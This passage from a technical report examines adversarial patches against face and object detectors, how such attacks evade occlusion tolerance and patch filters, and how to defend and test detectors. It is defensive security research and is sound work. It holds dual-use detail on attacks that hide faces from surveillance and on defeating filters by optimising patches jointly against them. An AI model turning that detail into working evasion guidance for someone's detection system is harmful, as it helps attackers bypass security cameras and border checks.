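| Vehicles, patch beside the vehicle | 56.2% | 39.7% | 10.9% |

In the second row, the random patch lowers the score by 4 points and the computed one by nearly 72. The vehicle paper attributes the drop mainly to the computed pattern. That is right for a patch beside the vehicle, where an ordinary patch causes only 17 of the 45 points lost, but an ordinary patch on the vehicle already causes 36 of the 50. If a detector has little tolerance of occlusion, an attacker can do most of the damage without computing a pattern.

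*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) compares computed patterns with closely matched random ones. The patterns consist of flat-coloured cells, each around a seed point, and the attack moves only the seed points, so the random and computed patterns use the same colours and the same kind of shapes. A detector easily found people wearing the random patterns, but its performance broke down when they wore the computed ones.

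### Why a small area is enough

The second premise is that an attacker can change only a limited part of the face. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates how much such a limit hinders the attacker. The paper studies image classifiers, so its results apply to detectors only by analogy.

An image with d values can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. The classifier's decision boundary separates the points it labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. The smallest change that causes an error has length r, the shortest distance from the image to this boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat, only the part of a change perpendicular to it affects the image's distance from it. A random direction runs almost entirely along the boundary, so a random change typically has to be about √d times as long as r to cause an error. This ratio explains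 the advantage of computed noise over random noise described earlier.

Now suppose the attacker may use only m of the d dimensions, chosen at random, but can combine them freely. On average, those dimensions contain a share √(m/d) of the length of the direct route to the boundary. The smallest successful change is then about

r × √(d/m).

An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only 10 times as long as the minimum. Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks, restricting the attacker to as little as 1% of the dimensions, and the measured lengths were on average within 10% of the prediction. They also made a network mislabel a photograph by adding copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". They used 1/228 of the dimensions, for which the formula predicts a change about 15 times as long as the minimum, and the altered photograph still looked the same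 as the original.

A patch half as wide and half as high as the face covers a quarter of its values, so the formula gives a factor of 2. A face of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. In the linear model used earlier for noise, if changing all of them by 2 out of 255 is enough to hide the face, then changing 3,072 of them by 8 has the same effect. But a patch is visible anyway, so the attacker can replace each value completely.

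The calculation is rough, because a patch is a fixed block of neighbouring pixels and a network may rely more on the eyes than on the forehead. Large changes also take the image far beyond the region where a linear model is accurate, and an attacker has to suppress many of the detector's boxes. Still, the limit on area restricts the attacker much less than it seems to, because stronger changes can make up for the lost area.

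The result also weakens the first premise. An image can lie very close to the boundary and still survive nearly all random noise, since random changes rarely move it far toward the boundary. Robustness to random disturbances is therefore poor evidence that an image is far from the boundary.

### Do noise and attacks expose the same errors?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a network's mistakes on noisy images and its mistakes under attack are two forms of the same problem. If they are right, reducing one kind of mistake should reduce the other, which would give some support to the idea that tolerance of occlusion protects against an attacker.

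They start from the same flat boundary. Suppose each value of an image receives random noise with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. In their example, pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 5.54, more than 20 times as far away. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 moves each value by only about 1 out of 255.

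By the same formula, an error rate of 0.1% under noise gives a distance of 0.31, and one error in a million gives 0.48. Reducing the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the size of the change that an attacker needs. A distance of 1 would require an error rate below one in 10²³. Ford and colleagues similarly conclude that protection against attacks requires errors under heavy noise to fall to essentially zero.

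For curved boundaries, a theorem shows that the median distance from noisy copies of an image to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ), the value for a flat boundary. A high error rate μ therefore guarantees that errors are nearby, but a low error rate does not guarantee that they are far away. The inference about face detectors requires them to be far away.

In their experiments, training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attacks, and adversarial training, which trains a network on images computed to fool it, reduced errors on noisy and blurred images. But both kinds of training made the networks worse on fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast level, an adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 from a photograph of a panda, based on noisy copies that the network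 labelled "miniature poodle". An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of that distance.

Noise moves an image in every direction at once, so a test with noise samples all directions at least a little. Scarves and masks vary in only a few ways, so a detector could handle all of them without improving in the directions that a computed patch uses.

More recent work tends to treat natural and adversarial robustness as separate properties that partly overlap. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) distinguishes adversarial perturbations, which are usually fine-grained, meaningless noise, from fog and blur, which alter the structure of the whole image. Earlier work found that adversarial training can make a model worse on data unlike its training data, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds exceptions when the attacks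 used in training are small. Among the general detectors in *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, those that scored higher on clean images also tended to score higher under a weak, single-step attack, while model size made no difference.

Even when every disturbance in a test is an attack, averages can mislead, because an attacker is free to choose the type that harms the model most. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten image classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks. The usual test limits how far each pixel value may change. Adding attacks with other limits, such as on the total change, lowered the models' average accuracy under attack by 12.3 percentage points and their accuracy against the worst type by 23.5.

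*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise between average-case and worst-case training, in which training aims for correct answers under nearly all disturbances of a given size. This suits a system that faces only natural disturbances, but an attacker who computes a patch searches for the rare disturbances that such training leaves out.

### Tolerance that comes with greater weakness

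An even stronger objection to the inference is that a more tolerant network can be easier to attack. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, which had similar size and accuracy and were trained the same way. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, the type behind most of the face detectors in this report. DeiT-small is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares and weights them using a mechanism called attention.

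Each image consisted of 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In one test, the researchers damaged randomly chosen squares with Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions at the highest severity. In the other, they filled one to four squares with content computed against the network. The table gives the share of images that each network then got wrong, out of those that both had classified correctly before:

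| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 squares corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 squares corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 squares corrupted | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| All 196 squares corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 square computed | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 squares computed | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 squares computed | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer does better in every row with natural damage but worse in every row with an attack. A single computed square covering about 0.5% of the image harms it more than corrupting the whole image does.

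Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. When natural damage makes a square useless, the transformer gives it less weight and relies on the others. But an attacker can compute a square that makes the network give the most weight to the part it should ignore. To check this, Gu and colleagues measured which pixels most affected the output. For DeiT-small, the most influential pixel lay inside the computed square in 8.3% of cases, compared with 0.17% for ResNet-50. The transformer was also about equally easy to fool wherever the square was, while ResNet was mainly vulnerable near the centre.

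Transformer-based detectors have the same weakness. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that directly disrupts attention in these detectors with changes too faint to see, and reports that it works better than earlier attacks. The earlier attacks were mostly designed for convolutional detectors and transfer poorly to transformers. An attacker who doesn't know which type of detector a camera uses may therefore choose the wrong attack.

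Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, found a similar conflict for rotation. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The rotation column gives its accuracy on images turned by a random angle of up to 180 degrees, and the attack column its accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255:

| Training | Unchanged images | Rotated images | Under attack |
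|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| With rotated images | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotated images | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial first, then with rotated images | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |

Adding rotated images to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points. Training on rotated images after adversarial training removed the resistance to attack completely. In ordinary networks, resistance to weaker attacks also fell step by step as the rotations used in training grew larger, and the average distance to the decision boundary shrank.

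They proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a simplified task. Each input has one strong feature that agrees with the right answer with probability p, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. Together, the weak features are very informative, but an attacker can reverse them all with small changes. If a classifier's accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, its accuracy on transformed inputs is at most η · p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and 99% accuracy under attack, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) had already proved a related conflict for rotations and shifts that an attacker chooses.

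The conflict between tolerating rotation and resisting attack is only partial. Kamath and colleagues gradually increased the size of the rotations and the strength of the attacks during training. Their best-balanced network, which first trained on rotated images, was 63.0% accurate on rotated images and 37.2% under attack. Both figures are higher than those from adversarial training with rotated images, but lower than the best results from training for one goal alone.

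An attacker may also deliberately use a natural change. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that classifiers fail when someone picks the worst rotation and shift for each image, and that training on randomly rotated and shifted images gave relatively little protection. The equivalent attack on a face detector would be for the attacker to tilt their head to the angle the detector handles worst.

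All of these experiments used classifiers, and several used tiny images. They disprove the general rule that tolerating occlusion brings security, but none tested whether training a face detector to tolerate coverings makes patches more or less effective against it.

### What makes an attack more expensive

Tolerance of occlusion removes one part of a patch's effect, the damage done by covering the face. On Yang, Wei and colleagues' detector, covering the face accounted for about a quarter of the recall lost to the face-like patch and a third of the recall lost to the best patch that avoids false faces. If the effects of covering the face and of the patch's pattern simply add up, the detector would still have lost the rest even if it had tolerated a plain patch perfectly.

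Tolerance of occlusion also protects against people who don't compute an attack. Someone who wears a scarf to avoid detection will often fail, so they need a pattern designed against the detector or one like it. Designing a pattern takes skill and a model to practise on, but a universal patch has to be designed only once because others can print copies. The printed attacks described earlier were less convenient because they worked best on people whose photographs had been used to compute them, or had been tested only on those people.

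An attacker also has to suppress every box that could mark the face. Yang, Wei and colleagues compare these boxes to an "ensemble defense", in which several models must all be fooled at once. This redundancy makes detection harder to attack than classification, but general detectors have it too, so it gives faces no clear advantage over other objects. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), for example, describes person detectors as harder to fool than classifiers.

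Small faces are more likely to show a real difference. On a face 16 pixels wide, a patch half as wide has 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 values, compared with 3,072 on a 64-pixel face. A camera cannot capture a detailed pattern in so few pixels, so a printed patch loses its effect with distance. However, a small face also has few spare anchors and usually a lower score, which helps the attacker. At a strict threshold, the detector may miss the face even without a patch.

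Finally, an attacker cannot steer a face towards a similar category, which Okano and colleagues identified as an obstacle for patches placed away from the face. This matters less for a patch on the face, since face-like patches may instead be exploiting the small false face on the forehead. An attacker who only wants to make a general detector miss an object does not need a second category either.

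Attacks on any kind of detector are harder in real scenes. *AdvScene* (2026) notes that a printed patch cannot change once it is in place, while its effect depends on the camera's path, the distance and the target's pose. An attempt to hide a face also fails if the face is detected even once. In Ma and colleagues' tests at 60 centimetres, the detector found the patched face in 11 of 645 frames. If frames were independent, the chance of at least one detection in 100 frames would be 82%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true chance is probably lower, but a patch that works in 98% of frames may still fail to hide someone who stays in view.

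Attackers often have only partial knowledge of the model they target. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) uses the term grey-box for attacks in which the attacker knows, for example, the model's design or has similar training data, but lacks its exact weights. Many attacks on face detectors are probably grey-box, because so many detectors use the same public designs and are trained on WIDER FACE.

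### What each error costs in use

How much the remaining weakness matters depends on who benefits from an error and whether anyone would notice it.

A watchlist camera compares the faces of passers-by with pictures of wanted people. If the detector misses a face, there is no alarm and no record, because the system has no expected count of faces. Suppose 10,000 people pass in a day, the detector finds 95% of them, and ten people on the list wear patches that always work. Recall over the whole crowd falls only from 95.0% to 94.9%, yet the detector has missed every person who tried to avoid it. Average recall is the wrong measure here because the people with a reason to hide are a tiny share of the crowd. A false detection usually causes only an unnecessary comparison, though a shirt printed with a wanted person's face could set off a false alarm.

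A border gate is meant to detect one face. If it finds none, the traveller has to try again or go to an officer, so hiding one's face gains nothing except perhaps a less strict check if the officer is tired. The dangerous error is to detect a face that isn't the traveller's, such as a print, and then accept it at both the recognition stage and the liveness check. Tolerance of occlusion mostly helps the gate's operator, since a detector that finds the real face beside the printed one can reveal the trick.

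A missed face matters even less when unlocking a phone, because the owner is holding it, notices at once and can type a passcode. A patch that stops the phone from finding a face locks out the person wearing it. A thief needs the phone to accept a false face, and depth sensing makes that harder. Phones can therefore use a high threshold and prompt the owner to look again.

The priorities are reversed for software that blurs bystanders, because missing a face is far worse than detecting a false one. Most bystanders are not trying to fool the software, so ordinary tolerance matters more than resistance to attacks. The failures described earlier on unusual cameras are a bigger concern than patches, unless someone wants to keep another person recognisable.

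### When hiding is the protection

The operator of a watchlist camera regards a person who wears a patch as an attacker, but a demonstrator may wear one as a defence against police recording who attended. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey methods that use computed changes defensively, including filters that people apply to their photographs before posting them. They reverse the usual terms, calling the owner of the image the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary". Most of the privacy filters they list aim to defeat face recognition, so the face stays detectable but is harder to link to a name.

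The reversal changes which experiments matter. A security team should plan for a white-box attack because it is the worst case. In Yang, Wei and colleagues' experiments, a patch computed on the target detector hid nearly every face. A protector, however, seldom has access to the system that will process their picture, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues regard tests on unseen models as the demanding ones. When Yang, Wei and colleagues used patches from two less closely related detectors, the target still found about four in ten of the faces it normally finds, which is a serious failure rate for someone who depends on a patch for safety.

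Timing also favours the operator. The protector must choose a pattern before the picture is taken or published and cannot change it afterwards, while the operator can blur, compress or restore the image, or adapt the model to the pattern. An operator who keeps the video can run a better detector on it years later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues find that researchers have tested most protective methods mainly against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

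A patch can also expose its wearer. If it hides a demonstrator's face from the police camera's detector, it may also hide the face from the software a journalist uses to blur faces in the crowd before publishing the footage. Viewers would then see most of the demonstrator's face unblurred.

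## Defending and testing a face detector

A computed patch keeps most of its effect on a detector that tolerates occlusion, so an operator who expects attacks needs other defences. Researchers have tested nearly all of these defences on general object detectors, often only on the "person" category. For face detectors, the evidence covers little more than printed faces and the effect of compression and blur on computed noise.

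### Training for resistance

At each step of adversarial training, a program searches for the small change δ that most increases the detector's error L on a training image x with correct boxes y. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the changed image. The aim is to find the θ that minimises

the average over images of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ within a budget ε ].

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, measured the benefits and costs. They trained Faster R-CNN on the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, then attacked it with changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel value. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5:

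| Training | Unchanged images | Attack on the categories | Attack on the box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 58.5% | 19.0% | 40.3% |
| Adversarial, with a backbone already trained on attacked images | 69.7% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

The better backbone cuts the AP loss on unchanged images from 21.9 points to 10.7. Such backbones are publicly available, so the improvement is easy to obtain. But even the best version loses more than half its AP when the attack targets the categories.

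The equivalent figures for a face detector are unknown. The closest evidence comes from face recognition, where *FaceGuard* (2020) found that adversarial training lowered a model's accuracy from 99.13% to 98.27%, roughly doubling its error rate.

RobustDet seemed to avoid this drawback. It uses a small network to detect whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly. Its designers reported an AP of 41.5% under the attack on categories. Li, Chen and Hu tested the published model with the same limit on the attack, but with steps of 2/255 instead of 8/255. AP fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of the same detector with no defence. The small network detected only large changes, so it missed a series of small ones. In 2026, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* still described RobustDet as more accurate than adversarial training on attacked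 images, based on RobustDet's own evaluation.

Another approach limits how quickly a network's output can change. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if, for every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every layer has a constant of 1, so does the whole chain, because the constants multiply. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, applied this to SSD, the single-pass design on which RetinaFace partly builds. With adversarial training added, their detector scored up to 15 points higher on unfamiliar attacks than an ordinary SSD with the same training. They left the part that positions the boxes unconstrained, so the method improves resistance without guaranteeing it.

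A limit on the Euclidean length of the change suits faint noise better than patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, altering each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32-pixel patch by 0.3 gives a change of length 0.3 × √3,072, or about 17. One attack that Lébé and colleagues illustrate has a length of 2.

Researchers can also train models on patched images. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an adversarial version of Random Erasing, which trains face recognition models on rectangles optimised to make them fail. But an attacker can choose a position or pattern that was not in the training. *IPG* lists the variety of possible positions as a main difficulty and calls a comprehensive defence against patches "an elusive goal".

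### Finding the patch and painting over it

A filter can look for the patch before the detector runs, then blank it out or smooth it. This turns a computed patch into an ordinary covering, so the detector's tolerance of occlusion does help here. On Yang, Wei and colleagues' detector, a filter that found and blanked out every patch would raise recall from almost nothing to roughly 55%, the same as with plain noise in that place. Recall for bare faces is 73%, and to reach that the filter would also have to reconstruct the hidden forehead convincingly.

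Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine such filters on 11 general detectors, using 94 types of patch that hide people. Without a defence, the detectors' AP for people averaged 30.7%. These are the results for six of the filters:

| Filter | How it finds the patch | Average AP | Lowest AP | Against an attacker who knows about it |
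|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | A network trained to outline patches | 60.9% | 20.6% | Easily bypassed |
| LGS | Looks for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | Fails against smoother patches |
| Jedi | Looks for areas with unusually dense detail | 58.9% | 19.0% | Holds up fairly well, since plainer patches are weaker |
| PAD | Looks for areas that do not fit their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
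| NutNet | Compares the image with what a generative model expects | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weakens more than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | Uses a generative model with random steps | 56.2% | 12.0% | Weakens less than NutNet |

SAC takes 44 milliseconds per image and NutNet 71, but PAD takes about 30 seconds, which is too slow for live video. PAD also did worse than many other filters on photographs of printed patches, because it often misclassified people as patches and removed them. A filter for a face detector could also misclassify a patterned scarf or face paint as a patch.

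Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its size and complexity, which make an attack difficult to compute. This protection is weaker than Jedi's, because an attacker has to weaken the patch to get past Jedi's filter, while a better method of computing the attack could defeat PAD without weakening the patch.

Patches that look like ordinary pictures are harder to find. Against one type, SAC left AP unchanged at 73.5%, and PAD raised it by only 9.7 points. These patches also do less damage; the most harmful type in the same comparison lowered AP to 33.9%. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a larger variety of patches, its AP against a type absent from its training data rose from 4.2% to 71.3%. Another filter, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4% on the same type. Retraining on more patches therefore does not reliably make a filter effective against new types.

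In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten published patches onto photographs from ImageNet and COCO and trained classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones. When tested on the same patch it was trained on, the best classifier was right about 99% of the time. On patches absent from training, the best combination scored 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. Adding natural noise, also absent from training, lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points. They warn that the 99% figure can give "a false sense of security".

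With 80% accuracy, the classifier would be impractical for a busy camera. If it erred equally often on clean and patched images, it would raise 2,000 false alarms per 10,000 clean images. It also detects only the presence of a patch, so a filter would still have to locate it.

### Guaranteed detection

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size can hide a particular object in a particular image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a certified defence that works with any existing detector. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, blanks out each side of each line in turn, and runs the detector on the 120 masked images that result. Wherever the patch is, some of the masks cover it completely, so its pattern cannot affect the detector on those images. If the detector finds the object in one of them, ObjectSeeker can report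 it.

Most boxes found this way are duplicates of boxes from the full image. ObjectSeeker deletes a box from a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box from the full image, and merges the rest. An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a misleading box that causes the deletion of a good one. The proof therefore calculates how much of the object the reported box must still cover in the worst case. If m is the masked box and g the true box, that share is more than

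(0.6 × area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g.

Suppose a face measures 100 by 100 pixels and the detector finds exactly its lower half in a masked image. The box has an area of 5,000 pixels, none of it outside the face, so the guaranteed share is 3,000/10,000. ObjectSeeker will then report a box that covers more than 30% of the face, whatever the attacker does. If 3,000 of the box's 5,000 pixels lay outside the face, the share would be 0 and there would be no guarantee.

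Xiang and colleagues tested the guarantee for a square patch covering 1% of the image. They counted an object as certified if the reported box had to overlap it at all, which is much more lenient than the usual IoU of 0.5. The detector's thresholds were set so that, with no attack, it found 80% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 60% of those in COCO:

| Allowed position of the patch | Certified objects, PASCAL VOC | Certified objects, COCO |
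|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On it | 18.0% | 15.5% |

AP on unattacked images fell by only about one point. Running the detector 120 times takes a lot of computation, but Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics processors and other improvements.

The last row matters most for faces, because an attacker can wear the patch. In a 640 by 640 pixel image, a patch covering 1% of the area is 64 pixels square. It could completely cover a 64-pixel face, and no method can guarantee detecting that face. On a 128-pixel face, the same patch covers a quarter of the box, as Yang, Wei and colleagues' patch did. If the patch is on the forehead, a mask can remove it and leave the lower half of the face visible. If it is in the centre, even the best mask leaves only a strip containing a quarter of the face.

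Face detectors may cope with such strips better than general detectors, since designers often train them on randomly cropped faces, but this is a guess because ObjectSeeker's tests did not include a face detector. ObjectSeeker's guarantee covers only a single patch that hides an object, and does not limit how many false faces a patch can create. Xiang and colleagues could certify only 5.1% of objects against two patches, each half as large, that were allowed on the objects.

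DetectorGuard, an older certified method, raises an alarm when it suspects an attack. With the same detector, it did so on 5.2% of unattacked PASCAL VOC images and 2.4% of unattacked COCO images, and it certified fewer objects than ObjectSeeker. In 2026, Lébé and colleagues still described certified defences for object detection as at an early stage. Certified defences are also less accurate than the best filters against known attacks. In Zheng and colleagues' test with one patch, YOLOv3 had an AP of 87.4% with NutNet and 69.2% with ObjectSeeker. But ObjectSeeker's guarantee for certified objects also holds against new patches, which may defeat NutNet.

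### Changing the detector

An attacker computes a patch against a particular detector, so constantly changing the detector can make a system harder to attack. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for cars that need to see stop signs. For each frame, it uses random numbers to slightly adjust the detector's weights, producing ten different detectors. It gives each one a slightly different version of the image and combines their results. An attacker who knows how the system works still cannot know the random numbers in advance.

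Running all ten detectors cuts the speed on a small onboard computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4. AdROD therefore has a mode that runs only one detector and tracks its detections from frame to frame. If an object suddenly vanishes, AdROD switches on the other detectors.

This trigger would be less useful for faces. A person who enters the picture already wearing a patch may never be detected, so there would be no detection to vanish. The trigger might still work if the person approaches from a distance, since printed patches weaken with distance. Wu and colleagues tested AdROD against an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers, and it did better overall than five other defences. AdROD would need the same tests on faces.

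Adding a second, fixed detector offers less protection. It would catch some patches computed only on the main detector, but an attacker who knows about both can compute a patch against them together, as Li, Yang and colleagues did with noise against four face detectors. A second detector is more useful against backdoors, which Le Roux and colleagues proposed it to counter.

### Comparing frames, cameras and bodies

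A video system can keep following a face after a single detection, so a patch has to work in nearly every frame. But accepting a single detection also lets through more false faces. If a detector had a 1% chance of mistaking a clock for a face in each frame, independently of the other frames, it would have a 26% chance of at least one false detection in 30 frames. The system can reduce these errors by requiring two or three detections in nearby frames.

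Several cameras help for a similar reason. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches from different angles and distances. With the filters in use, the detectors' AP for people was 30% to 50% lower within 30 degrees of the front than at wider angles. A second camera well to one side may therefore find someone whom the front camera misses, though it also sees less of the face. Bastian and colleagues combined four views of staff's bodies in an operating room and located faces that the face detector had missed. An attacker who knows the cameras' positions can design patches for several views, but one pattern has to work in all of them.

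Matching faces to bodies is the only defence in this section with results from a face detector under attack. In their 2026 paper, Ibsen and colleagues used RetinaFace to find faces and YOLOv7 to find people, then measured the vertical distance from the top of the person's box to the top of the lowest face. This distance is small for a real face and much larger for a face on a T-shirt. The check separated all 1,608 images of T-shirt attacks from 152 images of people without such shirts. The liveness checks they had tried earlier, which looked only at the face, did much worse.

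The method assumes that only one person is in view, which suits a border gate but not a street. Ibsen and colleagues acknowledge that it would also miss a print held in front of the real face, and suggest combining it with a liveness check. An attacker who knows about the method could also try to hide from the person detector. Ibsen and colleagues cite a patterned T-shirt that did this with a success rate of 57% against YOLOv2. If either detector finds nothing, the check returns no result, and the attack's effect depends on how the rest of the system handles that.

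### When no face is found

When the detector finds no face, a gate can stay closed and leave the check to an officer, and a phone can require its passcode. Software that blurs bystanders can estimate the head's position from the body and blur that area, though it will sometimes blur the back of a head.

A watchlist camera has no equally simple option. When the system detects a person but no face, it can record the person as "not checked" instead of treating the frame as empty, and try again with another camera. Sending every such case to a guard would create a lot of work. In the earlier example of 10,000 passers-by, the guard would receive about 510 cases, and only ten (2%) would involve a patch. Many of the others would be people looking down or away.

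### Setting the threshold for a test

A test should begin with the threshold the system uses in service, because a good AP does not show how many faces it finds at that setting. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection*, the paper that introduced SCRFD, showed this with TinaFace, then the leading detector on WIDER FACE. They argue that systems in use need a precision above 98% to avoid frequent false alarms, and raised the score threshold until TinaFace met that requirement. These are its results on the hard validation faces, with the photographs at several sizes:

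| Longer side of the photograph | AP, all boxes | AP, precision above 98% | Computation per image (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,650 pixels | 93.0% | 75.0% | 1,022 |
| Original, about 1,024 pixels | 91.4% | 70.6% | 508 |
| 640 pixels | 81.4% | 53.9% | 173 |

The third column also gives a good estimate of recall. If precision stays between 98% and 100% over the part of the curve that counts toward the AP, recall lies between the AP and the AP divided by 0.98. TinaFace finds 75% to 77% of the hard faces at the largest size, but only 54% to 55% at 640 pixels. It misses the rest even without an attack. A test with large photographs and a low threshold would count many faces as found that the system misses in service.

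Precision also depends on how many faces appear on camera. A detector that finds every real face and reports one false face per 100 frames has a precision of 200/201, or 99.5%, on a street with two faces per frame. In a corridor where one frame in 50 contains a face, its precision is 2/3. The tester should therefore set the threshold on footage from the place where the camera will work, and report the number of false faces per hour. The threshold must then stay the same during the attacks.

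### Measuring an attack

The tester first measures recall on ordinary faces at that threshold, then covers part of each face with a plain patch, and then replaces it with a computed patch of the same size in the same position. The plain patch is the control, as it was for Yang, Wei and colleagues. Kumar and Agarwal's experiments with noise show why a control matters. A patch lowered YOLOv8's score on COCO from 36.7% to 33.4%, and a patch with noise lowered it to 15.9%. They conclude that noise makes patches more effective, but their table has no result for noise alone, and the noise itself may account for most of the drop.

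Evaluations also need to report results by face size. When Guo and colleagues scaled the WIDER FACE validation photographs to a longer side of 640 pixels, 79% of the hard faces were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 52% were smaller than 16 by 16. A single average over such a set is a poor measure of how well a detector finds the face of someone standing at a gate, and portraits are a poor test for crowds.

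Guo and colleagues' survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* lists four measures for attacks on detectors: the fall in average precision (AP), the fall in correct detections, the rise in false ones, and the share of objects that disappear. AP can mislead under attack, as explained earlier, so the test should report missed faces and false detections separately.

The next round of attacks has to target the whole system, including the defences. These invented figures are for a system that tries to find patches and paint over them, tested on 300 faces of similar size:

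| Test | Faces found, of 300 |
|---|---|
| No patch | 294 |
| Plain patch | 270 |
| Patch computed on the detector alone | 261 |
| Patch computed on the detector and the filter together | 120 |

The last row shows that the filter stops only an attacker who doesn't know about it. The first three rows alone would suggest that it removes nearly all the effect of the pattern. Even the last row may make the filter look too good if the tester's attack was weak. RobustDet's failure is a reason to try several step sizes, more steps and different starting patterns, and to keep the result of the strongest attack. If the system uses random numbers, the tester should compute a patch that works on average over many of them.

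The tester should not average the results of different attacks, because an attacker may be able to try them all in advance. Suppose one attack hides 100 of 300 faces, another hides 90, and 40 faces are in both groups. Average recall is 68%, but an attacker who uses whichever attack works on each face can hide 150 faces, which reduces recall to 50%.

Printed attacks need a separate test with the real camera, at the distances and in the lighting where it will be used. A tester can run digital attacks on thousands of photographs, but physical tests need volunteers and are usually much smaller, so the tester has to consider how much a small test can prove.

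### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a detector finds the face in all 300 trials of a test. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% would do this about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At 95% confidence, the test therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%. For a camera that sees 10,000 faces a day, that could still mean 100 missed faces a day.

More generally, if there are no misses in n trials, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. Misses raise the limit. With 300 trials, it is about 1.6% after one miss and 2.6% after three. Drawing a separate conclusion for each face size takes the full number of trials at every size.

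The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but 300 frames of one volunteer are closer to a single trial, because whatever makes the detector fail on that person's face will probably affect most of the frames. Ibsen and colleagues' face-and-body check raised no false alarms on 152 images of ordinary visitors, which would put the false alarm rate below 2% if the images were independent. But the images show only 19 people, and counting each person as one trial raises the limit to about 15%, far too high for an airport. They also chose the best threshold using the same images, so new visitors could produce more errors.

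### Official guidance

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, revised in 2023, covers testing biometric systems against presentation attacks. As Ibsen and colleagues quote it, such an attack is something presented to the sensor "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". This definition covers both a printed face and a patch worn to prevent detection. One of the standard's measures is the share of impostor attacks that the whole system accepts. A face detector that never found a face would score perfectly on this measure, so testers also have to report how many ordinary users the system detects.

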